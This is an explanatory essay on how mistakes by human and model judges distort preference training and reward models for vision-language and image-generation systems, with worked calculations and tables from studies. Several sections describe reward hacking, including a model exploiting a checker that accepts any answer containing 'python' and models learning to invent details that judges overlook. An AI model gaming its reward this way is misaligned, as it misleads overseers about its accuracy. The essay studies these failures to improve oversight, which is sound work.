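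### When judges overlook the same mistake

Suppose one of two descriptions invents an object in the background. Each judge has a 60% chance of overlooking it and choosing that description, perhaps because it reads better. With three judges, the majority is wrong if all three miss the mistake or exactly two do:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

A majority vote among three judges raises the error rate from 60% to 65%, and with 101 judges it would be about 98%. A reward model would score the worse description 0.41 higher than the better one if trained on individual choices, and 0.61 higher if trained on the three-judge majorities.

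Larger datasets have a similar effect. Among ten such pairs with one label each, the worse description wins most of the comparisons 63% of the time and the better one 17% of the time, so a small dataset might favor the better description by luck. With 1,000 pairs, the worse description wins most of the comparisons almost every time.

Robust DPO can make this error worse. Suppose background mistakes occur in 10% of pairs, and judges are wrong on 60% of those and 10% of the rest. The overall error rate is 15%, so a developer who knew this would set e = 0.15. On the pairs with background mistakes, judges prefer the truthful description 40% of the time. The correction converts this to (0.40 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.30), or 36%, which is further from the truth. This happens because judges are wrong on more than half of these pairs, while the correction uses the much lower average error rate.

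A rate of 60% is much higher than the average implied by SHEEP, where annotators missed or rejected at least 11% of the planted mistakes. It could still be realistic for some kinds of mistake. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites research on text summaries in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors. It also warns that mistakes can be correlated across annotators.

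Systematic errors are also easier for a model to learn than random ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that models tend to learn a simple rule that removes a lot of loss, even if the rule is undesirable. No rule predicts random slips, but "more background detail is better" might predict thousands of judges' choices. A reward model that learns this rule will also reward details that no judge has checked.

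Training the vision-language model on those scores amplifies the error. Suppose the model starts out adding an invented background object to 10% of its descriptions, and the reward model scores such descriptions 0.41 higher, matching the judges' 60–40 preference. With β = 1, the ideal result under the formula above raises the share to 14%. With β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the share rises to 87%. Real training usually stops short of this ideal, but the calculation shows how a mild error among judges can lead the model to invent objects regularly. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model representing what judges overlook, because answers that benefit from the oversight score higher and training makes them more frequent.

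Some of the best experimental evidence comes from automatic checkers, such as programs that mark mathematics answers. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, a model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors, though another model collapsed at 30%.

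In a controlled experiment in the same review, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its true accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it, because the advantage was too small. Human judges are less predictable than such a checker, so their shared errors may be harder to exploit, although a vision-language model that already hallucinates doesn't have to discover that behavior.

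### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers have tested training on visual preference data by adding errors of their own. Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025), in *DenseDPO*, did this for a model that generates five-second videos from text. People had compared about 10,000 pairs of videos one second at a time. The team randomly flipped 20% or 40% of these labels, retrained the model each time and scored its videos with an automatic judge:

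| Labels used | Match with prompt | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 |
| All, no flips | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| All, 20% flipped | 0.846 | 0.368 | 0.602 | 0.678 |
| All, 40% flipped | 0.782 | 0.250 | 0.556 | 0.668 |
| Half, no flips | 0.806 | 0.305 | 0.589 | 0.655 |

Flipping 20% of the labels reduced the gain in visual quality by 4% and the gain in matching the prompt by 18%. Flipping 40% reduced them by 68% and 87%. The steep drop fits the theory, in which the signal is proportional to 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of labels flipped. The signal falls from 1 with no flipped labels to 0.6 at 20% and 0.2 at 40%.

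Wu and colleagues suggest that the quality of labels may matter more than their quantity, because training on half the labels with none flipped gave better results than training on all of them with 40% flipped. In the same table, however, the full set with 20% flipped did better than the clean half, so having more labels was the better choice at that lower error rate. Their method may also be unusually tolerant of random errors. Each pair of videos can have up to five labels, one per second, and the loss adds up their effects, so correct labels for other seconds can partly offset a flipped one. This can't happen within a pair of image descriptions that has only one overall label.

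The closest test on models that answer questions about images comes from Truong, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *φ-DPO*. They trained a model on five subjects in turn, from satellite images to finance, and used preference pairs to keep it from forgetting the earlier ones. Each preferred answer was the dataset's reference answer. A language model wrote a plausible but flawed alternative, and five specialists spent about a month checking the results. The team then added noise to the preference data:

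| | No added noise | 15% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy, average of five subjects | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Satellite images | 85.7% | 83.1% |
| Medicine | 69.7% | 67.5% |
| Driving | 57.7% | 56.2% |
| Science | 61.6% | 60.4% |
| Finance | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| Average change in accuracy on a subject after later training | −0.4 points | −1.3 points |

These losses are small, but they are weak evidence that preference training tolerates judging errors. The paper doesn't say whether the noise consisted of swapped labels, poor alternatives or something else. At every step the model also trained directly on the reference answers, which presumably stayed correct when noise was added to the preference pairs. The test covers only the team's own loss function, which limits the influence of any one group of pairs. Ordinary DPO reached 71.7% without added noise, but the paper reports no result for it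 with noise.

Random label flips show the effect of careless judging, and they are less harmful than errors that judges share. A reward model that performs well despite random flips may still learn the shared errors.

### Errors with a direction

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the added errors less random by letting the chance of a flipped label depend on features of the pair, such as the length of the answers. As the share of flipped labels grew, all the existing methods became much worse at predicting preferences between text answers. Ordinary DPO was among the quickest to decline, while robust DPO held up moderately well. A method that estimated how likely each pair was to be flipped did best, and its estimates closely matched the built-in pattern of errors. With real judges, nobody knows that pattern in advance, and a preference for long answers could be an error or a legitimate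 taste.

Wu's team found a naturally occurring bias toward videos with little movement. Video generators tend to produce clean footage when little moves, and distorted limbs or flickering when a lot does. Annotators comparing two independently generated videos therefore often chose the nearly still one, even though the prompts described a lot of movement. After standard DPO training on about 10,000 such choices, the videos looked better but moved less. On 419 prompts about human actions, an automatic measure of motion fell from 83.7 to 72.6.

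On the prompts used in the flipping experiment, the amount of motion fell from 0.680 to 0.535, whereas randomly flipping 40% of the labels had reduced it only to 0.668. The gap is large, though the comparison is inexact because the two experiments used different kinds of video pair. The team also tested the explanation by building each pair from a single real video, so that both versions had similar motion. Training on those pairs gave scores of 0.652 on the same prompts and 80.0 on the human actions, much closer to the original model's.

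The annotators may have been right that the still videos looked better. But the form recorded only one overall preference, so their choices also favored a lack of motion. Image descriptions could come to include invented details in the same way if judges reward fuller descriptions and rarely check the background of the image.

### A reward model that missed hallucinations

Sun's team had a related problem in early experiments with LLaVA-RLHF, where their reward model sometimes missed hallucinations in the answers the vision-language model wrote during training. They call the result reward hacking, meaning that an answer can earn a high score without people judging it to be better.

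They trace the weakness to how they built the reward model. It began as a copy of a vision-language model that already hallucinated, with its last layer changed to produce a score. If the reward model can't tell whether an image contains a cup, it can't reliably penalize an answer that invents one. The team considered collecting fresh judgments of the new answers, a common remedy for text models, but saw no guarantee that more preference data would make the reward model much better at catching such errors. Giving it human-written captions of the image, while keeping the same preference labels, reduced the problem. This suggests that the labels contained useful information that the reward model couldn't connect to the picture.

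The team penalized long answers, but one published example shows that a long answer can be more truthful than a short one. The question was about the sex of a person riding a motorcycle, but the motorcycle in the image was parked with nobody on it. Two earlier versions of the model answered "a woman" and "a man". The version trained with RLHF correctly replied that the image showed only a parked motorcycle, but used about 80 words to do so.

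### Reward models that barely use the image

A reward model can match its judges very well without learning to compare answers with pictures. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models on three sets of visual preference data and then repeated the training and testing with every image removed:

| Accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
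|---|---|---|---|
| With images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Trained and tested without images | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Trained with images, tested without | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

Removing the images made little difference, so the wording of the answers alone must usually have been enough to predict the label. Length explains part of this. The preferred answer was the longer one in 68% of RLHF-V pairs but only 32% of POVID pairs, so a model could do fairly well by favoring longer answers on RLHF-V and shorter ones on POVID. But accuracy stayed high when the researchers balanced the lengths, so the models must also have used subtler patterns.

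These patterns often failed on other data. Reward models trained on one dataset and tested on another averaged 68.1% accuracy, compared with 91.4% when tested on the same dataset. One trained on POVID scored 47.8% on another dataset, slightly worse than guessing. Li and colleagues divided the pairs from unfamiliar datasets by whether a text-only model got them right. On average, the ordinary reward models were 39.5 percentage points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong, where looking at the picture should help most.

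POVID is the clearest case of a reward model failing despite correct labels. Its rejected answers are standard answers with hallucinations inserted, so the labels should be right whatever a human judge thinks. The inserted text often describes things the question didn't ask about. A reward model can learn to reject answers that contain such details and get every test pair right without learning what makes an answer false.

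The failure can affect the answers users see. Li's team had a model write 64 answers to each question and used a reward model to pick the best. When the reward model was trained on RLHF-V, scores on a general test of visual skills fell from 43.4 to 39.9, below the model's score without selection. Scores on a hallucination test rose from 3.26 to 3.55, so the reward model had learned something useful about truthfulness but misjudged other qualities.

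To tell whether a reward model's mistakes come from the labels or from the model itself, we need pairs of answers where the correct one is known independently of the judges. If the judges chose the truthful answer but the reward model scores the hallucination higher, the labels aren't at fault. If the judges also chose the hallucination, the reward model has probably learned their error, and a model that fit the labels more closely would only reproduce it more faithfully.

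### Are the judgments preferences at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise a more basic objection. RLHF assumes that people have preferences about a model's answers and that the form records them. Decades of survey research show that people also answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. The paper calls the first kind of response a non-attitude and the second a constructed preference, and distinguishes both from genuine preferences and from measurement artifacts, such as misread instructions.

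The evidence comes from two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people rated conversations or requests on 100-point scales. One annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, but these proportions don't apply to annotations in general because they selected the cases for their inconsistency. In PluriHarms, 16.7% of ratings of equivalent but differently worded requests differed by more than 30 points.

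The more consistent half of annotators also rated requests as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This is good evidence that the choice of annotators shifts the result in a particular direction, and that their inconsistency isn't noise that averages out. It doesn't show that the consistent annotators were right, since someone who rated every request 100 would also be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering by consistency would produce a better reward model.

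The argument applies only weakly to simple questions of visual fact. According to the paper, the usual assumptions are reasonable when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views and use a form that doesn't distort those views. "Is there a cup on the desk?" meets these conditions fairly well. A judge who overlooks the cup has a false belief about the picture, which is a different problem from having no preference. People's answers about images also seem fairly stable, since few people in Collins's study changed their label when they saw an image again.

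Comparing two whole descriptions is closer to the cases that worry Ghafouri's team. A judge who notices no difference but has to pick a winner will choose almost at random. One who has to weigh a wrong color against a missing person may have no settled view of which is worse and decide by whichever detail stands out. Judges can also differ over what "hallucination" or "helpful" means, with each applying their own meaning consistently. Ghafouri's team notes that repeating the question would not reveal this.

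For visual facts, filtering out inconsistent annotators could keep the more harmful errors in the data. It would remove people who make random errors, which a reward model tolerates fairly well, but a judge who never checks the background could pass every consistency test. Guo's volunteer, for example, answered repeated questions consistently but was not always right.

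## Alternatives to an overall human preference

A judge who compares two answers about an image has to find the errors in both, weigh them against each other and record the result as a single choice. Developers have tried four alternatives: having people correct errors instead of ranking answers, giving the reward model facts about the image, using other models as judges, and constructing pairs of answers in a way that determines which one is better. The clearest gains in truthfulness come when a person or a model checks one claim at a time. Every method still depends on a source of information about the image, such as an annotator, a caption or a list of objects, and passes on that source's mistakes.

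### Correcting the wrong words

For *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had Muffin, a vision-language model, answer about 1,400 prompts, and annotators rewrote the wrong parts of each answer. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Of the corrections, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

The corrected answer becomes the preferred one and the original the rejected one. Suppose Muffin lists a mouse, a keyboard and a cup of coffee on the desk, and an annotator changes the cup to a phone. The two answers differ only there, so they have the same style and nearly the same length, and the annotator doesn't have to decide whether an invented cup is worse than a missing phone.

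The team trained Muffin on these pairs with a version of DPO that gives corrected words more weight. Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in an answer. Here the score is

(U + γK) / (u + γk)

where U and K are the summed log-probabilities of the unchanged and corrected words, u and k are the numbers of such words, and γ is 5. If 10 of 64 words are corrections, they make up 16% of the answer but carry 48% of the weight.

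People then marked the hallucinations in each model's answers to 146 questions. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one error:

| Type of error | Muffin | Muffin trained only on VQA v2 | Full RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 74.7 | 65.1 | 55.5 |
| Object | 33.6 | 34.3 | 21.9 |
| Position | 16.4 | 17.1 | 7.5 |
| Number | 26.0 | 17.1 | 14.4 |

The paper's headline figure is a 34.8% reduction in object errors. Errors of any type fell by 26%, and half of that reduction came from extra training on VQA v2, which has short answers written by people. The VQA training did not reduce errors about objects or positions, so the corrections probably explain the improvement there. On an automatic test that covers only common COCO objects, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell much further, from 50.5% to 12.2%. A developer who relied on that test alone would badly overestimate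 how truthful the model had become.

Yu and colleagues also found that 200 corrected answers reduced hallucinations about as much as 2,200 overall preferences from LLaVA-RLHF. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of corrections, because only the corrections dealt with Muffin's own mistakes. A different model had written the answers in LLaVA-RLHF.

An overlooked error does less harm when annotators correct answers than when they compare them. In an overall comparison, the description with the invented cup can win, and training then makes such cups more common. If an annotator corrects the description but misses the cup, it appears in both versions, and the model learns almost nothing about it from the pair. If annotators notice 70% of errors, for example, 2.65 corrections per answer imply about 3.8 errors, of which about 1.1 remain. A wrong correction does more harm than a missed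 error. If a non-expert changes "sidewinder" to "Saharan horned viper", training pushes the model towards the mistake with five times the normal weight. The people who mark the final answers may overlook the same kinds of error as the annotators, in which case the measured error rates are too low.

Corrections keep superficial patterns out of the data less completely than the team argues. Li, Wen and colleagues showed that a reward model can usually pick the preferred answer in RLHF-V pairs without seeing the images. The corrected passages must therefore differ in wording from the hallucinations they replace, perhaps because hallucinations tend to be stock phrases.

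### Checking the pairs and grading the errors

*Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) also checked the corrections and gave serious errors more weight than slight ones, but it used models where RLHF-V had used people. It started from 8,386 existing pairs, based on errors that GPT-4 models had found in image descriptions. Two small models then judged whether each preferred answer was an improvement, and a pair was kept if at least one of them approved it.

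The judges rejected 568 pairs (7%). When the team added two worked examples to the instructions, the same judges rejected 1,254 (15%), so the number of "bad" pairs depended heavily on the prompt. Another model rewrote the failed answers, and a different model approved 244 of the rewrites with the original instructions and 746 with the examples added.

To take severity into account, the team scored errors from 1 (minor) to 3 (major) and used the loss

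−log σ(β(h − λs))

Here h is how far training has raised the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, s is the average severity divided by 3, β is 0.1 and λ is 0.5. With these settings, severity makes very little difference. At the start of training, when h is 0, a pair with only major errors produces a gradient 2.5% larger than it would under ordinary DPO, and less than 2% larger than a pair with only minor errors produces. The experiment therefore can't show whether grading errors by severity is a good idea.

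Training on checked pairs with severity scores reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object from 53.0% to 36.0%, but ordinary DPO on the unchecked pairs reduced it to 37.7%. The version with stricter checking did worse, at 40.3%. Alqahtani and colleagues ran each version only once, so differences of a few points may be chance, and they had no person audit the approvals. On POPE, a yes/no test of object presence, the F1 score fell from 84.2 to 83.9, and the descriptions covered slightly less of what was in the pictures. The models seem to have become more cautious without getting better at recognizing objects.

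### Giving the reward model the facts

The reward model for LLaVA-RLHF sometimes missed hallucinations, so Sun and colleagues gave it written facts about each image, both in training and when it scored new answers. It received five human-written captions for each COCO photograph, and three written explanations of the right answer for each question from another dataset. Where a question had a known answer, such as "yes" or option B, the team also subtracted a penalty for wrong answers.

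The ablation compares versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. MMHal-Bench is the team's own hallucination test, LLaVA-Bench measures the general quality of answers, and MMBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Higher is better in every column:

| | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | POPE (F1) | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 1.8 | 86.3 | 82.7 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 1.8 | 93.4 | 82.7 | 48.9 |
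| RLHF with added facts | 2.1 | 94.1 | 81.5 | 51.4 |

Ordinary RLHF made the answers more appealing but no more truthful, although the annotators were told to consider hallucinations first. Adding facts improved truthfulness a little. But MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the captions from that of the penalties.

This method improves the reward model but leaves the human choices unchanged. If annotators preferred the description with the invented cup, that pair still trains the reward model to prefer it, though the captions may help the model detect a discrepancy. Captions also omit most of the background, so when none mentions a cup, the reward model can't determine whether the cup is absent or was too unimportant to mention. If it learns to penalize whatever the captions omit, it will penalize true details as well as invented ones. The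 slight drop on POPE is consistent with this but too small to prove anything.

MMHal-Bench has the same weakness. GPT-4 graded the answers without seeing the images, using a list of objects and a reference answer written by a person. Sun's team reports that GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination. However, they measured this on answers from two early models, and they had picked the questions because one of those models hallucinated on them. A grader that called nearly everything a hallucination would have done well on that model's answers. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 unreliable on the same test because the written information was incomplete, and had people judge hallucinations instead.

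### Models as partners in relabeling

A model can also help by pointing out things that people missed. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested this while the Prague group was relabeling ImageNet. The group had by then relabeled 31,250 images in 625 categories, leaving out most wildlife that only experts can identify. The new labels contradicted the original label on 2,972 images, and GPT-4o's answers differed from the new labels on about 1,520 of these.

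Annotators looked at the images again with four sets of labels in random order: GPT-4o's, the group's own, ImageNet's and another model's. They didn't know the source of each set. They replaced the group's label with GPT-4o's, or added GPT-4o's to it, on 52.6% of the disputed images where the group had recorded one object and 49.5% of those where it had recorded several.

That amounts to nearly 800 corrections on images that trained people had already labeled carefully. The disputed images make up only about 5% of the total and are among the hardest, so this doesn't show that the annotators are wrong half the time. It also doesn't show that GPT-4o is right half the time, since the annotators had no independent source of truth.

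Volkov and colleagues cite these results in favor of combining people and models, which makes sense for objects that annotators overlook. Hiding the source of each label also keeps annotators from deferring to a machine. But just seeing an option can make it more attractive, as Penquitt's experiment with suggested classes showed. Including a plausible wrong label among the four would have shown how often annotators accept an unfounded suggestion. Combining people and models also does little to make up for missing expertise when the model confuses the same two snakes as the annotators.

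### Models that judge alone

Guo used two much newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for wrong labels without human help. He counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. For ImageNet validation images, he checked their verdicts against ReImageNet, the Prague group's finished relabeling:

| Images | Labels that are wrong | Rejected labels that are wrong | Wrong labels that the judges find |
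|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 11% | 68% | 47% |
| Images that all eight of a set of classifiers get wrong | 51% | 83% | 66% |
| Images selected by ImageNet-Hard's rule | 49% | 90% | 72% |

On the random sample, the models' rejections were more often right than those of ReaL, the 2020 relabeling by crowd workers. Only 36% of the labels that ReaL rejects in that sample are wrong according to ReImageNet, although ReaL finds slightly more of the wrong labels (56%) than the models do. Two groups of people can therefore disagree with each other about an image more than one of those groups disagrees with a pair of models.

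The models did far worse on ImageNet-A, the test for which people had picked out clear pictures of single objects. A volunteer who labeled a sample without seeing any model's answer reached a decision on 140 images and found 14 wrong labels. The two models flagged one of the 14. With so few errors, the exact share they catch is uncertain, but it is very unlikely to be close to the 47% to 72% in the table. People had already checked ImageNet-A, so the mistakes that remain may be unusually subtle.

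The usual correction for an imperfect auditor makes this worse. Both models rejected 4.0% of the labels in a larger sample from ImageNet-A. On the random ImageNet sample, they missed 53% of wrong labels and rejected about 2.7% of right ones. If they made errors at the same rates on ImageNet-A, the true share of wrong labels would be

(0.040 − 0.027) / (1 − 0.53 − 0.027) = 0.03

or 3%, whereas the volunteer's labels put it at 10%. Guo's own corrections gave between 0% and 3%. A developer who measures a model judge's error rates on one collection of images can't assume that they hold for the next.

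Requiring two models to agree removes mistakes that only one of them makes, but not those they share. In *Seeing Clearly without Training*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models look for hallucinations in answers about satellite and aerial images, and scored each model against the other two. GPT-5.2 reached an "accuracy" of 93%, but this figure measures agreement. The team calculated it only for cases in which the other two models agreed, which leaves out many of the difficult ones, and if all three models misread the same blurred roof, all three are scored as correct. The researchers also compared a sample with human judgments, which ranked the three models in the same order.

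### Checking one claim at a time

Model judges do better with smaller questions. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a vision-language model write several answers to the same prompt, changing only the random seed so that the style stayed similar. A language model split each answer into separate claims and turned each claim into a yes/no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?" A vision-language model then used the image to estimate the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Each answer started at zero and lost a point for every claim where "no" was more probable, and the answer with the higher score became the preferred one. The team also dropped some pairs so that preferred and rejected answers differed in length by less than a word on average.

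When a model judged answers claim by claim, people agreed with 96.7% of the resulting preferences. When the same model graded whole answers, they agreed with only 66.7%. Both figures count ties as agreement, because people only had to find the preferred answer at least as good as the other. If people regarded a third of the pairs as ties, choosing at random would also score 66.7%, so the grades for whole answers may have contained almost no information. Training on those grades only reduced the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 54.5% to 53.1%, whereas training on the claim-by-claim judgments reduced it to 20.6%.

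After four rounds of training with fresh answers each time, the rate fell to 10.5%. On the 146 questions for which people mark every kind of hallucination, the share of answers with an error fell from 67.1% to 44.5%. This was lower than the judging model's own rate of 53.4%. In another experiment, a model judged its own claims, and its error rate still fell from 52.7% to 35.6%. Such a model must be better at answering a direct question about an object than at leaving out an object that isn't in the image when it writes freely.

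Splitting an answer into claims means the judge doesn't have to weigh errors against each other and is much less influenced by style, but the judge can still misread the image. A model biased toward seeing people on every street may describe a pedestrian who isn't there and then, when used as the judge, mark that claim correct. A wrong button color also lowers the score as much as an invented person does, and omissions don't lower it at all.

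RLAIF-V did better than human corrections in one comparison, but this is weak evidence that the model was the more accurate judge, because who wrote the answers seems to have mattered more than who judged them. Training on RLHF-V's corrected answers left hallucinated objects in 28.5% of descriptions, compared with 10.1% when the model being trained wrote both answers to the same prompts and another model judged them. When Yu and colleagues replaced the preferred answers with the human-corrected ones, the rate rose to 25.7%, even though they considered the human-corrected answers to be of higher quality. They suggest that the human corrections introduced superficial differences in wording.

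### Scenes that a program can check

Li and colleagues removed the judge in their September 2026 study of verifiable rewards. A program creates a scene of colored circles, squares and triangles, lists the relations that hold in it, and uses some of them to write a prompt, which might ask for three red circles to the left of two blue squares. An image generator draws a picture from the prompt. A second program finds the patches of each color, classifies their shapes and checks every requirement. To check "left of", it compares the average horizontal positions of the two groups and requires a minimum gap.

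The prompt and the rules in the code determine the correct answer, so the result doesn't depend on a human judge who might overlook a circle or prefer a prettier picture. The definitions of "red" and "far enough to the left" are still conventions, but the program applies them the same way every time. This works because the scenes contain only eight colors and three shapes on plain backgrounds.

Training on easy scenes raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, from 2.8% to 28.3% on a test with much harder scenes. On 160 ordinary prompts, people preferred the trained model's images to the original model's 71.6% of the time. Adding the scenes to an existing training reward produced images that people preferred 58.6% of the time to those from training on that reward alone. The training also made some images look worse. In one published example, a vase is drawn as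 a flat shape without shading.

None of this shows that a model will describe real photographs more truthfully, because the program checks whether a picture matches a text, and the people in the experiment compared generated pictures. Other researchers have derived questions and answers from artificial scenes since at least 2017, so the method could in principle train models that answer questions. These experiments don't test whether practice on colored squares would help such a model find a chair half hidden behind a tennis player.

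### Captions with one fact changed

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, published in October, paired web captions of real photographs with incorrect alternatives. The original caption always counts as the better answer. Some edits changed a detail, such as turning a red fence into a blue one. Others shuffled the clauses or swapped the ending for that of another caption, and in 15% of pairs the rejected text was the caption of a different image. The team used these pairs to train a very small reward model, a single layer of weights that takes the internal activity of an existing vision-language model as input. The smallest version has 2,048 weights.

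The method assumes that a real caption is usually more accurate than a damaged copy, so it tolerates some wrong captions. In the team's simplified model, if a share η of the original captions is right, the reward model scores a true statement log(η/(1 − η)) above a false one. With η at 90%, the gap is 2.2, the same as for judges who choose correctly 90% of the time. Errors that appear in both captions mostly cancel out, much as they do in RLHF-V. If a caption calls a sidewinder a viper, the copy with the altered fence does too, so the reward model learns nothing about snakes from that pair.

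Using the reward model to improve captions was harder than training it. When it picked the best of 16 captions for a COCO photograph, the chosen caption contained about as many hallucinated objects as the captioning model's default caption. The team then trained a new version on the captioning model's own outputs, using an automatic check to decide which were right. With this version, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell by 5.1 percentage points.

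For captions, that automatic check compares the text with COCO's object labels, so the method needs human labels but not human preferences. Because the labels miss some visible objects, the check counts a correct mention of an unlabeled chair as a hallucination. The team measured the improvement with the same labels and acknowledges that the result shows only that captions mention fewer absent COCO objects, not that they are more truthful in general.

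It also reports that 44.6% of the model's captions contained a hallucinated object before training with DPO. This fell to 41.4% after one round on pairs chosen with the automatic check, and to 41.2% after one round on random pairs. A drop in hallucinations after any preference training is therefore poor evidence that the preferences were accurate, unless researchers also test random ones.

### What a judge's benchmark score is worth

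Multimodal RewardBench scores a judge by how often it picks the answer the benchmark records as better. The best judges scored 72.0% when the benchmark appeared in early 2025. The largest reward model in the October 2026 study scores 73.3% on the publicly available pairs, and GPT-4o scores 72.8% on the same pairs. Li's team compares its models with judges from 2024, so these numbers don't show how well the frontier models of late 2026 would do.

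The overall score also hides large differences. The benchmark has two general categories, one for correctness and one for preference:

| | Correctness | Preference | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.6% | 69.0% | 71.5% (72.8% on the public pairs) |
| Largest caption-trained reward model | 72.6% | 63.6% | 73.3% |

The model trained on altered facts is better at judging correctness and worse at matching people's preferences, as expected from its training. In the safety category, the smallest version scored 99.8% and a version four times its size scored 18.7%. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to answer length, because one version scores longer answers higher and the other scores them lower. The gap put the smaller model ahead overall, although the larger one does better in the other categories combined.

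Two reward models with similar scores can behave differently. The team trained one on edits that an older image-and-text model could detect and another on edits that it mostly could not. The two models scored within a percentage point of each other on the benchmark's other categories but 6.4 points apart on a separate test of spotting hallucinations. The version that reduced hallucinated objects in captions scored lower on reward benchmarks than the versions that didn't. Developers who want truthful captions would do better to test a judge on their own model's answers.

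### Is agreement with people still the final test?

Nearly all these studies rely on human judgment at some point. People confirmed RLAIF-V's preferences, compared the generated images and marked the hallucinations that remained after RLHF-V. One could object that if people make the final judgment, no method can be shown to be better than they are, and developers might as well use human preferences from the start.

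The objection is largely right for matters of taste. Whether one generated image is more pleasing than another depends on what people think, so a 71.6% preference is the relevant result. On matters of fact, such as whether there is a cup on the desk, other evidence can show that people's answers are wrong, as it did with the snake photograph. If a program drew the scene, researchers can know how many circles it contains and measure the accuracy of both people and models.

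The people who carry out the final test can also work under much better conditions than those who supply the training data. A few experts can spend a minute on each claim in a few hundred answers, which would be impractical for tens of thousands of comparisons. It therefore makes sense to check an automatic judge against a small number of careful human judgments.

Agreement with human labels becomes a misleading target once a judge is about as accurate as the labels. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's recorded choices are wrong. A perfect judge would score 90%, and one that had learned the annotators' mistakes could score 100%. If a judge's errors are unrelated to the annotators', a score of 73.3% implies it is right on about 79% of pairs (0.9 × 0.79 + 0.1 × 0.21 = 0.73). At that level, better agreement probably still means better judgment. A judge that scored above 90% would have to be repeating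 some of the annotators' errors.
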